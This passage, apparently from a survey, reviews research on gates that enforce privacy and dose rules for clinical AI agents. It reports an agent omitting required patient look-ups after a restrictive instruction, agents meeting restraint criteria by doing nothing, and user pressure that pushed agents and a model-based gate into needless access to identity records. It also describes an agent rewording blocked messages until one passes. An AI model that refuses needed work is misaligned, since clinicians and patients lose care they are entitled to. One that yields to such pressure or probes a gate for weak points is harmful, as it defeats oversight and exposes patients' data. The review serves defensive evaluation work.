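Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace on four agents: a shopping assistant, an airline assistant, a hospital record assistant and a bank's assistant for opening accounts. All four ran on GPT-4o mini, a small, older model. The researchers set up the agents to do whatever the user asked, so that the model's own refusals would not be counted as actions the gate had blocked.

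For each agent and each predicate they ran 100 dialogues that tried to bring about a violation. They compared C-Trace with two filters that look at one event at a time: a simple one that blocks any tool call containing certain sensitive categories, and Presidio, Microsoft's software for finding personal information in text. The hospital assistant violated the rules in these shares of its dialogues:

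| Violation attempted | No gate | Category filter | Presidio | C-Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using data without consent | 50% | 45% | 46% | 0% |
| Using data for an undeclared purpose | 73% | 67% | 69% | 0% |
| Collecting unnecessary data | 85% | 0% | 46% | 0% |
| Disclosing data after erasure | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0% |

The two filters prevented few violations of the consent, purpose and erasure rules, because they don't record what the patient agreed to or asked the hospital to delete. The category filter stopped all the unnecessary collection because it blocked every tool call that contained health data or certain other kinds of data. It also blocked 56% of the harmless dialogues in which users volunteered sensitive details. C-Trace blocked none of these dialogues, and the other three agents also had zero violations with it. It added about two millionths of a second per event.

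The zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the test gave C-Trace the correct data categories for every event and a separate program checked for missed violations using the same policy as the gate. A gate that implements its four rules correctly must score zero under those conditions. Kahani and colleagues present the result as a check of the logic, not as a guarantee for real deployments.

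A language model also checked 251 of the violations from the ungated runs, using the text of the GDPR but not the rules of the gate or the judging program. It classified 88% of them as violations, but only 71% of those involving consent, because it is debatable when a message sent through a customer support channel needs separate consent.

A real gate will sometimes misread the data. To imitate this, the researchers hid each category from C-Trace with a probability of 10%. Across all four agents, it then missed at most 12% of the violations of any kind. In a separate test they added wrong categories at the same rate, and C-Trace raised false alarms on up to 16% of harmless traffic. The 16% comes from the shopping assistant. The hospital assistant had fewer false alarms but some of the worst misses:

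| Rate of category errors | Consent violations missed | Unnecessary collection missed | Disclosure after erasure missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| 25% | 28% | 13% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 42% | 34% | 48% | 34% |

C-Trace still caught every use for an undeclared purpose, but the researchers had introduced no errors into the purposes, so this test can't show how well the gate works when a purpose is wrong. The errors they did introduce were random and independent, whereas a real detector is more likely to miss the same kind of phrase every time. A clinic whose doctors often use that kind of phrase would do much worse than average.

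### The wrong legal ground for a hospital

The hospital case study treats the patient's explicit consent, under Article 9(2)(a) of the GDPR, as the legal ground for using health data. But European clinics usually rely on Article 9(2)(h) to provide care, so C-Trace's first predicate would stop the metformin agent from reading most patients' kidney results.

The predicate allows treatment to skip the consent check if it is marked as a legitimate interest. Legitimate interest is a legal basis under Article 6, but Article 9 has no exception for it. Marking treatment this way would do little harm, since Article 9(2)(h) applies anyway. But if the clinic also marked "patient outreach" as a legitimate interest and used its diabetes records to advertise a weight-loss programme, the gate would skip its only consent check and permit an unlawful use of health data.

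The repair is to give the gate a lawyers' list that pairs each purpose π with an Article 6 basis and, for health data, an Article 9 exception. The gate would then require both:

use for purpose π IMPLIES basis₆(π) AND exception₉(π)

It would check for a consent event only where the lawyers had entered consent as one of the two. This would also help the bank's assistant, which relies on a legal obligation that is missing from the published formula.

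The other predicates would need work too:

- Like the simplest formula of Arfelt and colleagues, the consent formula ignores a later withdrawal. It also doesn't require the consent to come from the person whose data the agent is using. That matters little in a chat with one customer, but a clinical agent may handle 40 patients in a morning.
- The list of data necessary for treatment includes "health" as a single category. The metformin agent could therefore open a patient's psychiatric history as freely as her kidney results.
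- The erasure formula forbids naming a patient after any erasure. If she had asked the clinic to delete an old marketing profile, the agent could no longer put her name in a message to the pharmacist. Kahani and colleagues say that a clinic can add the GDPR's exceptions to this rule.

None of these faults could lower C-Trace's scores, because the program that judged the attacks used the same policy.

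### Records opened but never mentioned

Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles the metformin example. They replaced the identifiers in their synthetic records with traceable made-up values to spot any that reached an agent's answer. In each trial, the agent first chose which tools to call, then wrote its answer from what they returned. If it opened the identity tool but none of the traceable values appeared in its answer, the researchers counted the trial as silent access. Someone reading only the answer couldn't tell that the agent had opened the identity details.

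Five of the nine tasks needed no identifiers. The other four consisted of finding one, such as a telephone number. The researchers combined the tasks with four sets of instructions to the agent:

- gather everything available,
- act as an ordinary diagnostic assistant,
- avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, or
- follow a formal institutional policy that restricts the identity tool.

They also worded the user's request in seven ways. One was a plain request, and the other six added pressure, such as urgency, an order to disregard restrictions, or an unsupported claim that someone had approved the access. Each model had 22,000 trials for each wording it received. Three models received five wordings each and two received one each, for a total of 374,000 trials.

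For the five tasks that needed no identifiers, the original wording gave these results:

| Model | Needless look-ups, last three sets of instructions combined | Silent access, same trials | Needless look-ups under the formal policy | Silent access under the formal policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% | about 4.6% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
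| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When told to gather everything, the first three models made needless look-ups in 14% to 97% of trials, GPT-5.5 did so in 21%, and Claude Opus 4.8 still made none.

Pressure from the user caused most of the failures. Across the last three sets of instructions, the three weaker models opened the identity tool in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials when the request was plain, but in 43% to 76% when the user claimed that someone had already approved the access. A hurried doctor might make that claim in good faith, so attackers aren't the only risk a clinic has to plan for.

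The look-ups brought no clear benefit either. GPT-5.4 scored the answers on a four-point scale, and those written after a needless look-up scored no higher on average. The scoring was rough, though, and a second model often gave different scores to the answers it rechecked.

Claude Opus 4.8 had a perfect record of avoiding needless look-ups, but under the instruction to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, it also omitted 15.4% of the look-ups that the other four tasks required, or about 308 out of 2,000. For example, an agent can't confirm a patient's telephone number without opening it. The model may have interpreted "strictly necessary" more narrowly than the researchers meant, but one run isn't enough to tell. A test that counted only needless look-ups would have ranked this model first despite these omissions.

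### Three gates that had the answer

Lee and colleagues then collected 5,188 look-ups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the formal policy and passed them through three gates. In the first, the same model reviewed its own proposals, and in the second, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them. The third was a fixed rule that permitted a look-up only if the type of task required identifiers.

| Gate | False permits, out of 1,356 needless look-ups | False denials, out of 3,832 required look-ups |
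|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 12 (0.89%) | 48 (1.25%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 22 (0.57%) |
| Fixed rule | 0 | 0 |

All three gates cut silent access from 3.7% of trials to almost nothing. But Lee and colleagues describe these figures as an upper bound on how well such gates would perform, because they had sorted the nine tasks by whether each one required identity, contact or insurance details, and then gave the gates the same criterion. The two models only had to apply that criterion to tasks that fitted it neatly. The fixed rule read the researchers' own label for each task, so it could hardly go wrong.

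A clinic would have to write the criterion itself, and some of its tasks wouldn't fit the criterion. Suppose the metformin patient's kidney result comes from an outside laboratory, and the agent has to check the name and date of birth on it before using it. The task normally needs no identifiers, so the fixed rule would block the look-up. The agent would then have to stop or set the dose from a result that might belong to somebody else.

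Other features of the experiment also made the test easier to pass. No clinician checked the labels. The identity tool returned ten fields at once, so a look-up for a telephone number counted as necessary even though it also exposed the patient's social security number. The researchers tested for false denials under only two of the seven kinds of request, and the agent could not try again after a refusal.

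### Should the gate be a rule or a model?

All 12 of DeepSeek's false permits came from trials in which the user had told the agent to disregard restrictions. The gate read the user's request as part of its evidence, and pressure that worked on the agent sometimes worked on the gate too. Claude Opus 4.8 also read the requests and made no false permits in 1,356 decisions, but this is an observed rate and does not rule out future errors. The fixed rule does not use the user's words, so no wording can change its verdict. Only the fixed rule therefore meets the first section's standard for a hard constraint.

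A rule also takes much less computation than a language model. *NOMOS*, a 2026 paper that tested agents outside medicine, compared a rule-based gate with a language model that checked every action that would change a record. It found no significant difference in how many tasks the agents completed. Checking with the model took 347 extra calls over 250 simulated tasks, while the rule took a few millionths of a second per decision. A model is worth the extra computation when the type of task isn't known in advance and has to be worked out from free text.

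Even a fixed rule stops being a hard constraint if the software lets actions through when the gate crashes. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), another test outside medicine, does this deliberately so that a programming error won't block legitimate work. For sensitive data, Kahani and colleagues instead recommend blocking whenever the gate can't classify an item. A hospital would have to choose between allowing and blocking by default for each kind of action, since a wrongly blocked action can harm a patient too.

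### Messages between agents

Some systems divide the work among several agents, and patient data can leak from one agent to another without leaving the hospital. *Maris* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied a hospital outreach system with four agents. One supervises, one chooses which group of patients to contact, one searches the patient database, and one writes text messages to the patients. They share a group conversation, so the agent that only chooses the patient group also receives every patient's name and telephone number.

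Maris makes the agents communicate in messages with named fields and checks a separate copy of each message for every recipient, so it can hide a telephone number from one agent and show it to another. Because the field is called "phone", the gate doesn't have to detect telephone numbers in running text, which is where C-Trace is weakest. The method would help much less if a field held a doctor's free-text notes.

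Cui and colleagues treated the agent that chooses the group as compromised. Without Maris, patient data reached it in 80% of 20 tasks, and in 75% when the researchers had it ask for the data. With Maris, no patient data reached it, and the system still completed all 20 tasks. A second rule blocked any outreach based on a database search more than an hour old, so that the hospital wouldn't contact someone who had since opted out. The checks added about 5% to the running time. The researchers based both rules on general GDPR principles and left out health-specific law. They also used GPT-4o mini, so the failure rates without Maris may not hold for current models.

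### Does a gate stop the agent from finishing its work?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, tested gates on MedAgentBench, a set of 300 tasks in a simulated hospital record system, with GPT-5 as the agent. The benchmark came with no safety or privacy rules, so the researchers had language models write some. Of the 57 requirements that applied to the agent, they judged that ordinary program code could enforce 34, and they implemented 23 of those. Of the remaining 11, ten needed medical knowledge that the researchers didn't have, such as the right dosage units for each drug, and the benchmark already enforced the other.

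When the rules were only in its instructions, GPT-5 broke at least one of the 23 rules in 23% of the ordinary tasks. It broke a rule in 62% of a separate set of 50 tasks, in which a simulated user tried to make it do so. With the gate, it broke none, but this result was also guaranteed because the same checks defined the violations and blocked them.

A more informative result is that the share of tasks the agent completed rose from 59% to 67% with the gate. Hong and colleagues suggest that the agent learned from a refusal which rule it had broken, then found a correct way to do the task instead of finishing with a wrong result. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because another version of the agent without a gate completed 64%, which was not statistically significantly different from 67%. Still, there is no sign that the gate reduced the number of tasks completed.

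The researchers had to add inputs to six of the agent's eight tools to make these checks possible, and the agent itself filled them in. The rules came from language models, not from HIPAA or the GDPR, so the finding that code could enforce 60% of them doesn't apply to either law.

### Testing a gate against an outside standard

Most of these tests were scored against the gate's own rules or the criterion behind them. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) used a separate standard. Three radiologists decided in advance what an agent may, must and must not write in each of 48 simulated cases, and neither the agents nor the gates could see this standard. For 43 of the cases, the researchers also made a second version containing a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that gave the wrong side for a collapsed lung.

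Six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, worked through every version at three levels of protection. The first was ordinary access permissions. The second added 11 fixed rules, which checked, for example, whether a cited report existed and was current. The third added a language model that compared each entry with the patient's documents. Errors counted as severe if they could immediately affect care.

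| Protection | Attempts with a severe error | Actions blocked | Blocks that were justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | none | none |
| Fixed rules | 16.7% | 196 | 71 (36%) |
| Fixed rules and a model | 13.2% | 595 | 191 (32%) |

The two gates together removed about a third of the severe errors. The effect of the fixed rules alone was so small that it could be due to chance. The choice of model mattered more than the gates. With permissions only, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made a severe error in 7.3% of attempts and GLM-5.3 in 27.1%.

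Most of these errors were false or unsupported clinical statements rather than privacy breaches, but the way the gates failed matters for both. About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. One rule caused half of the fixed rules' unnecessary blocks by rejecting any claim about the status of a report or task that nobody had written a check for. A gate with an incomplete list of HIPAA's permissions would likewise block actions the law allows. The unnecessary blocks had little effect in the simulation, because the agents could revise a blocked entry twice and completed about as many tasks as before. In a hospital, each one would require another attempt or take some of a clinician's time.

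In 24% of the attempts with at least one justified block, a severe error remained, sometimes because the agent deleted only the claim that the gate had flagged and resubmitted the rest. Similarly, an agent blocked from sending a patient's address in one field could still leave it in a paragraph of notes.

Eminovic and colleagues also tried a much stronger checker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with two of the agents. It blocked about half as many actions but didn't reduce errors any further. The agents had usually opened the misleading document and often cited it, so the problem is more likely that a false statement from a real document looks well supported to any checker that relies only on the documents.

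These gates checked what the agents wrote but let them read anything their permissions allowed. If an agent had opened a patient's home address while preparing a report on her lungs, neither gate would have stopped it, and the error rates would not have changed.

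## Where do the facts that a rule depends on come from?

Many of the gates in those tests were given facts that a hospital would have to find for itself, such as the type of task or the categories of data in a message. In a clinic, these facts are spread across several systems, and some can come only from the person or agent making the request.

Suppose the metformin agent wants to send the insurer a summary. Before a gate can apply the rules, it needs six facts:

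| Fact | Where a hospital can get it | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is asking | The login system | The agent runs under a shared account, so nobody can tell which clinician it is working for |
| In what role | The staff directory and the rota | A doctor is acting as a researcher that day |
| About which patient | The patient index, care-team lists and appointments | A doctor covering for a colleague is missing from the list |
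| For what purpose | An order, an appointment or an insurer's request, if there is one | The agent or its user simply states a purpose |
| What the data contain | Field names for test results, but only the text itself for notes | A sentence about addiction appears in a note about diabetes |
| Whether consent stands | The consent register | The patient withdrew by telephone and nobody recorded it |

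If each of the six facts were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all six would be right about 94% of the time. Some wrong facts wouldn't change the verdict, but others would, so even a gate with perfect logic would make mistakes.

### Purposes that are merely asserted

Purpose is the hardest of the six facts to establish. A login is fairly good evidence of who somebody is, but nothing comparable shows why they want a record, and an agent under pressure to finish its task may state whichever purpose gets the request allowed.

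A clinic can make the stated purpose more reliable by tying it to a record the agent didn't create. For example, the gate could permit the summary only if there is an open approval request for this patient from this insurer. That would stop the agent from sending the summary to the wrong insurer and calling it "payment", though a member of staff could still open a false request.

False purposes are a practical problem between organisations too. Epic, which makes hospital record systems, accused SelfRx, a company that manages chronic conditions, of retrieving over 100,000 records for financial gain. Olsen (2026) reports in *Epic dismisses claims against SelfRx in medical record misuse lawsuit* that SelfRx says it doesn't know who took the records, so the requester's identity can be as doubtful as the purpose. Another company, GuardDog Telehealth, admitted improper record sharing in an Epic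 court case, according to Healthcare Dive's *Trendline on Interoperability*.

Requests on TEFCA, the US national framework for exchanging health records, carry a code for their purpose, such as treatment. A gate at the hospital that receives the request can check that the code is valid, but not whether the request is really for that purpose. To catch false codes, somebody else has to look for patterns across many requests. Olsen (2026) reports in *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* that the US health IT regulator has awarded a new contract to oversee the framework's rules as traffic grows.

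### What a document contains and who may receive it

A gate usually reads machine-readable labels that state the facts a rule depends on, rather than the documents themselves. A descriptive label records what a document contains, such as "laboratory report". A normative label records who may receive it, such as "doctors and nurses". Anyone can check a descriptive label against the document, but this doesn't work for a normative label because it records the clinic's decision. A kidney result, for example, doesn't show whether the clinic lets its nurses open it.

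*Privacy Conductor* keeps the two apart. Each document has a sensitivity tier, which is descriptive, and an access list of permitted roles, which is normative. The gate makes four checks and refuses at the first failure:

1. The requester has an active role.
2. The role is valid in the setting where the requester is working. A doctor doing administrative work can't use the doctor's role.
3. The role is on the document's access list.
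4. If the document is about a particular person, the requester is assigned to that person.

The fourth check uses an "assignment relation", a table of which staff are responsible for which people. The researchers tested the gate on every combination of 24 people and 105 synthetic documents, or 2,520 possible flows. Their policy permitted 259 of these, and the gate permitted exactly the same ones, which shows only that they had programmed it correctly. Without the assignment relation, a gate that checked only roles would have permitted 626 flows, including 367 in which the requester had a permitted role but no assignment.

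This gate doesn't take purpose or consent as separate inputs. Its designers rely on the role and the assignment to cover them. The gate ignores the wording of the request, so a false claim about purpose can't widen access. It also can't use a genuine purpose to narrow access. The agent has exactly the permissions of the person it works for. If the patient's doctor may open her contact details, the metformin agent may too, even when the task doesn't need them.

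### When a model writes the labels

Labelling a hospital's records by hand would take a great deal of work, but a language model could do it once, in advance. The researchers tested this with six models, running one both with and without extended thinking. Each model received the document, its type, the possible tiers and roles, and guidance to grant as few roles as necessary. The same gate then applied each model's labels to the same 2,520 flows.

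| Model | Tier correct | Access list correct | False permits | False denials | Decisions that changed over five labellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no extended thinking | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
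| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

Most of the 2,520 flows were easy to refuse, such as a billing clerk asking for a personnel file, so comparing the errors with that total makes them look small. With GPT-5.4's labels, the gate blocked 100 of the 259 legitimate flows (39%). With Claude Sonnet 5's labels, it permitted 289 flows, of which 64 (22%) were unauthorised.

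The researchers restored the correct labels one field at a time, reran the gate, and found that every false permit came from the access list. The tiers were easier to label, partly because the type of document nearly determines them. A table that gave each of the 21 document types its most common tier would have been right for 100 of the 105 documents, more than any of the models. But the table's five mistakes would all have been on clinical notes or insurance forms about matters such as mental health or addiction, and the models labelled nearly all documents of that kind correctly. A clinic could use the table for routine documents and a model to flag sensitive passages.

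Some of the models' "errors" on access lists may be reasonable disagreements. One person wrote the correct answers, an extra role counted as a failure even if it changed no decision, and the models had only general guidance on what the clinic wanted. Two human record officers might have disagreed too. The changes between repeated labellings are harder to excuse, because they don't depend on whose answers were right. With Claude Opus 4.8, the number of false permits ranged from 34 to 57 depending on which of five identical runs the clinic kept. The Claude models ran at their default settings and the OpenAI models at the least random setting available, which may partly explain the gap between the two families.

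A clinic also shouldn't test an agent against labels written by the model it runs on. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) used GPT-5.5 to regenerate the labels for a privacy benchmark, and GPT-5.5 then had the lowest violation rate, at 2.6%. The paper warns that this circularity should favour the model that wrote the labels.

### Can the model judge legality itself?

A clinic could instead describe each disclosure to a model and ask whether the law allows it. *GOLDCOIN* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained small models on invented cases built from HIPAA's clauses, then tested them on real US court cases. The best model decided whether HIPAA applied with 99.5% accuracy. But on 107 disclosures that HIPAA did cover, no model was right more than 79.4% of the time about whether the disclosure was permitted. About four in five of those disclosures were lawful, so a program that always answered "permitted"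 would have done equally well. The models named the relevant clause in at most 53% of cases.

*PrivaCI-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reused these court cases, added real and invented cases on the GDPR, and used an official questionnaire to generate cases on the EU's AI Act. DeepSeek R1 had the best HIPAA score, 89.3%. Accuracy generally rose when the researchers gave the models the correct sender, recipient, purpose and other facts, and rose again when they added the applicable law. So part of the difficulty is finding the facts and the right provision, not only reasoning from them.

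Later HIPAA scores are no higher. In *Context Reasoner*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the benchmark's cases and reached 88.4% on a HIPAA test set of only about 43 cases, so each case counted for more than two percentage points. *DAIS* (2026) left the HIPAA cases out of its main experiments because there were only slightly more than 200.

More recently, *Privacy Conductor* tested the same seven model configurations on 214 of the court cases. GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate, at 87.8%, yet it permitted 11 of the 20 disclosures that HIPAA prohibits. A model that missed all 20 but judged every other case correctly would have scored 90.7%. With only 20 prohibited cases, GPT-5.4-mini's true miss rate could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Newer models may do better, but overall accuracy on this test can't show that they catch violations.

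Scores on the GDPR cases are a little higher. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 92.2% for GPT-4o and 87.6% for GPT-5 when the models simply answered the question. But the benchmark's prohibited cases are real enforcement cases, while its permitted ones are company privacy policies and invented stories, so a model can get many answers right by recognising the kind of text.

*Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a second model as a checker to detect wrongly permitted flows on the same benchmark, and found that the model's knowledge of the norms limited what it could catch. In all the better-performing versions, more than 65% of the warnings were false alarms.

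### Rules need fields, but notes are prose

Many of the facts that a rule depends on exist only as text, which is the best argument for using a model somewhere in the enforcement process. A fixed rule can't detect that "sister phoned, her own dialysis starts Monday" contains another person's health information. A model usually can, but its answer isn't guaranteed to be correct. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) proposes using a model to extract the facts and then applying written rules to determine what follows from them. Each extracted fact is recorded, so a person can check how the model interpreted the text.

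Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, built a system of this kind for the GDPR and two other laws. GPT-5 translated the legal provisions into code, and a much smaller model answered questions about the facts of each case. For the GDPR, the system found 74.7% of the violated articles. When the researchers removed the step that turns each general question into one about the case at hand, such as whether a particular company had told people about a particular transfer, the share of violations found fell by almost 19 percentage points for the GDPR and by 38 points for South Korea's privacy law. Even well-written legal code depends on extracting the facts correctly, though a stronger model would probably have extracted more of them.

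Clinical notes are also difficult because one fact may depend on several words in different places. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) tested systems on instructions such as "MRI in 2 weeks". Two older models recognised the action almost perfectly but scored 0.51 out of 1 for matching it with the correct date. A pipeline that linked each action to its time expression and left the date arithmetic to ordinary code scored at least 0.986 on the same controlled test. Notes can record consent in a similar form, such as "happy to share results with the study until her next visit". A gate needs the recipient, the data and the expiry date, and must connect them correctly.

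Recording such facts in separate fields from the start is safer. If the clinician selects a study and enters an end date when the patient consents, no model has to recover those facts later. The fields also need to be small enough that a system can release one piece of information without another. *Privacy Conductor* labels whole documents, so it can't release the billing code in a record and withhold the diagnosis.

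### How small errors add up

Suppose a gate misses 1% of the violations an agent attempts, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance of at least one miss in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the miss rate. For 200 attempts this is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the expected number of misses is two. To bring the chance below 5%, the gate would have to miss no more than about one violation in 3,900. The 200 are attempted violations and not ordinary actions, so a well-behaved agent might take years to reach that number, while a badly behaved one on a busy ward might take a day.

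Assuming that misses are independent ignores the possibility that they are concentrated in a few clinics. Suppose 100 clinics each have 200 attempted violations, and the gate misses 1% of the total. If misses are independent, about 87 of the clinics will have at least one. But suppose the gate's only fault is that it doesn't recognise "SUD", an abbreviation for substance use disorder, and only one clinic uses it, in every note its agent tries to send. That clinic then has all 200 misses. A test that reports only the average miss rate can't distinguish these two situations.

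Real label errors do cluster. *Privacy Conductor* combined five labellings by Claude Sonnet 5 using a majority vote, which works well when mistakes are independent. The model's labels caused an average of 57 false permits per run. If each run had made its mistakes on random flows, the vote would have left fewer than one false permit. It left 66, more than any single run, because the model tended to make the same mistakes each time.

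A single wrong label can also cause repeated errors. If somebody marks a psychiatric report as available to billing staff, the gate will release it to every billing clerk assigned to that patient until somebody corrects the label. An agent that rewords a blocked message until one version gets through may have a success rate far above 1%, because it is searching for the gate's weak points.

### Blocking when a fact is uncertain

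When a label is missing or doubtful, a gate can fail closed, meaning it blocks the action. This protects patients from gaps in the data, but not from labels that are filled in but wrong. The gate in *Privacy Conductor* refuses by default, yet it still permitted between 9 and 64 unauthorised flows because the models had wrongly included some roles in the access lists.

Blocking an action whenever anything is uncertain would also stop nearly all work. *ContextLens* lets a model answer "not sure" about each of 32 GDPR provisions. Depending on the model, 98.6% to 100% of cases had at least one such answer, with an average of between five and seven per case. Those cases were short written summaries, and a hospital with good registers would have fewer gaps, but most of the remaining gaps wouldn't matter to the action in question.

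A gate can identify which missing facts matter by evaluating each condition as true, false or unknown. HIPAA requires at least one permission to hold and every restriction to be satisfied. If the permission for payment is true, an unknown consent to marketing doesn't matter. If the gate can't determine whether an attachment contains a therapist's separate notes, the overall answer is unknown, and the gate should hold the message for a person to check.

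A case in *ContextLens* shows how a system can reach an unsupported conclusion by treating unknown facts as false. Microsoft had updated its privacy policy and told its users. The model found no consent and no legal obligation, and could not determine whether a contract made the processing necessary. The system's rules then classified the case as prohibited, although the benchmark lists it as permitted. The researchers think the benchmark may be wrong, but the available facts did not settle whether the processing was permitted.

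Kim and colleagues treat missing facts the opposite way. Their system reports a violation only if the record establishes one. That is appropriate for a regulator who has to prove a case, but a gate that did the same would let data through whenever it found no evidence that consent was lacking. They also concede that their system can't distinguish a fact that is absent from the record from one that the model failed to extract. A clinic should distinguish them, because somebody has to ask the patient if the consent register has no entry for her, while the agent only needs to try again if the register didn't respond.

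## What happens to patient care when a constraint cannot bend?

A gate that protects a patient's privacy can also block a fact that her treatment depends on. Even an instruction can do this. Claude Opus 4.8 skipped necessary look-ups after researchers told it to avoid identifiers. A privacy rule can also make a clinical agent less reliable at following constraints that are meant to protect the patient's health, such as maximum doses.

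### Constraints that protect the patient's health

A dose limit is the simplest of these. European prescribing information for metformin sets the maximum daily dose by the patient's eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood:

| eGFR (mL/min) | Maximum metformin per day |
|---|---|
| 45 to 59 | 2,000 mg |
| 30 to 44 | 1,000 mg |
| Below 30 | None |

If a gate has a recent result, it can check a proposed dose against this table with one comparison. Without a recent result, it can't determine which row applies and should pass the case to a clinician.

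Other constraints concern the order of steps, as in GPAgentBench-2K, which Chen and colleagues built from 2,428 real consultations. Its agents can ask, examine, test, diagnose, treat or refer. Clinical experts designed the mask that keeps these actions in sequence, and the researchers applied it in every test, so the results don't show whether agents would follow the sequence without it. *TrustMed-RL* (2026) uses a similar design, in which the permitted actions also depend on the remaining budget and the state of the evidence.

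Limiting an agent's choices can also improve its work. When Chen and colleagues let agents choose among all six actions instead of two, diagnostic accuracy fell by up to 21 percentage points. The agents limited to two actions had already been given the information the other four would have revealed, so the drop came from the harder choice and not from missing information. A privacy mask is less helpful because it removes both the action and the information it would have revealed.

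Because the mask allows both referral and local treatment, the benchmark assigns a safety cost to each of two mistakes, missing a necessary referral and making an unnecessary one:

| Model | Necessary referrals missed | Patients referred unnecessarily, out of those a family doctor could treat |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | 13.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.2% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.2% | 38.4% |
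| Kimi K2.6 | 40.3% | 71.8% |

Of these four models, those that missed fewer necessary referrals made more unnecessary ones. A hard rule such as "refer whenever in doubt" would probably have the same effect, without making an agent better at recognizing which patients need a referral. The benchmark uses simulated patients and one institution's referral habits, and newer models may do better.

In training, Chen and colleagues relaxed the constraints into adjustable penalties. The penalty for a mistake grows while the agent makes too many of them. They capped the safety penalty's weight at 6 to keep training stable, so further violations could not raise it beyond that. Ordinary reward training had raised Qwen2.5 7B's rate of unnecessary referrals from 21.1% to 28.5%. With the adjustable penalties, the rate was 26.1%.

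Papers sometimes describe a looser constraint as hard. Keerthana and Gupta (2025), in *Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning*, propose "hard safety limits" for agents that support people with mental illness or addiction, but their formula sets a budget for the expected total cost rather than a hard constraint on each action.

### Avoiding harm by doing too little

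A 2025 workshop paper, *Natural Language Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision-Making in Virtual Patient Simulations*, describes an agent whose mask allowed only clinically feasible actions. The mask alone didn't make the agent safe, because a feasible action can still be harmful. The agent avoided over 96% of harmful actions but took 75% of the actions that the patients' conditions called for, and omitting a needed test or drug can hurt a patient as much as giving a wrong one. The paper reports that a cautious checklist strategy, which favoured completeness over efficiency, was less safe for older patients.

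*HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) scored agents on 195 simulated emergency medicine tasks. An agent's score is the share of criteria it meets, but failing any safety-critical criterion reduces the score to zero. For example, an agent scores zero if it orders a blood thinner for a patient who may have a tear in the aorta, even if it meets every other criterion.

Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one safety-critical criterion in 27.5% of runs and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. On tasks with many steps, the two models passed 1.0% and 0% of runs, although they typically met about half the criteria. These tasks contain many safety checks, and failing any one of them fails the run. The test applies this rule after the run has ended, so it measures unsafe actions but doesn't prevent them. The figures are approximate, because AI judges did much of the scoring and agreed with each other only moderately.

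Dent found a weakness in rules that only forbid actions. In 60 trial runs on ten further tasks, agents met about 93% of the criteria that called for restraint. An agent can meet such criteria by doing nothing, so Dent considers the scoring suitable for testing agents but not, as it stands, for training them.

Most medical agents rely on restricted tools and clinician review instead of such formal constraints. Fan and colleagues argue that developers should specify how much an agent may do on its own for each task, setting and set of permissions, rather than for the model as a whole. The same agent could then book a blood test by itself but need a doctor's approval to change a dose.

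### When a privacy rule hides a clinical fact

A program can check a dose limit and a privacy rule in the same way, but the two affect care differently. A dose limit is meant to prevent harm to the patient taking the drug, and it works better when the gate has more information about her. A privacy rule restricts the information available to the gate and the agent, so it can withhold a fact that would have prevented the harm.

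Suppose a patient on metformin has an eGFR of 50, which allows up to 2,000 mg a day. She also drinks heavily, which increases the risk that metformin will cause lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The only record of her drinking is in the files of a federally assisted alcohol treatment programme. She hasn't consented to the programme sharing them, so the privacy gate hides them from the agent under 42 CFR Part 2. The agent proposes 2,000 mg, and the dose gate approves it. Both gates have applied their rules correctly, but the dose may be unsafe.

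An allergy can be hidden in the same way if a doctor recorded it only in a restricted psychiatric note. A clinic can prevent this by keeping allergies in a separate list that every prescriber and prescribing agent may read. Other facts are harder to separate from the notes that contain them. *Impact of Electronic Health Records on Information Practices in Mental Health Contexts*, a review, cites a study in which primary care clinicians valued access to psychiatric information because it let them consider the side effects of a patient's medication.

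The clinic has to weigh two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a restricted record contains something that would change the treatment. Let H be the harm of missing it, and L the harm of opening a record that turns out to be irrelevant. Opening the record does less expected harm than leaving it closed if

p × H > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently p > L / (H + L)

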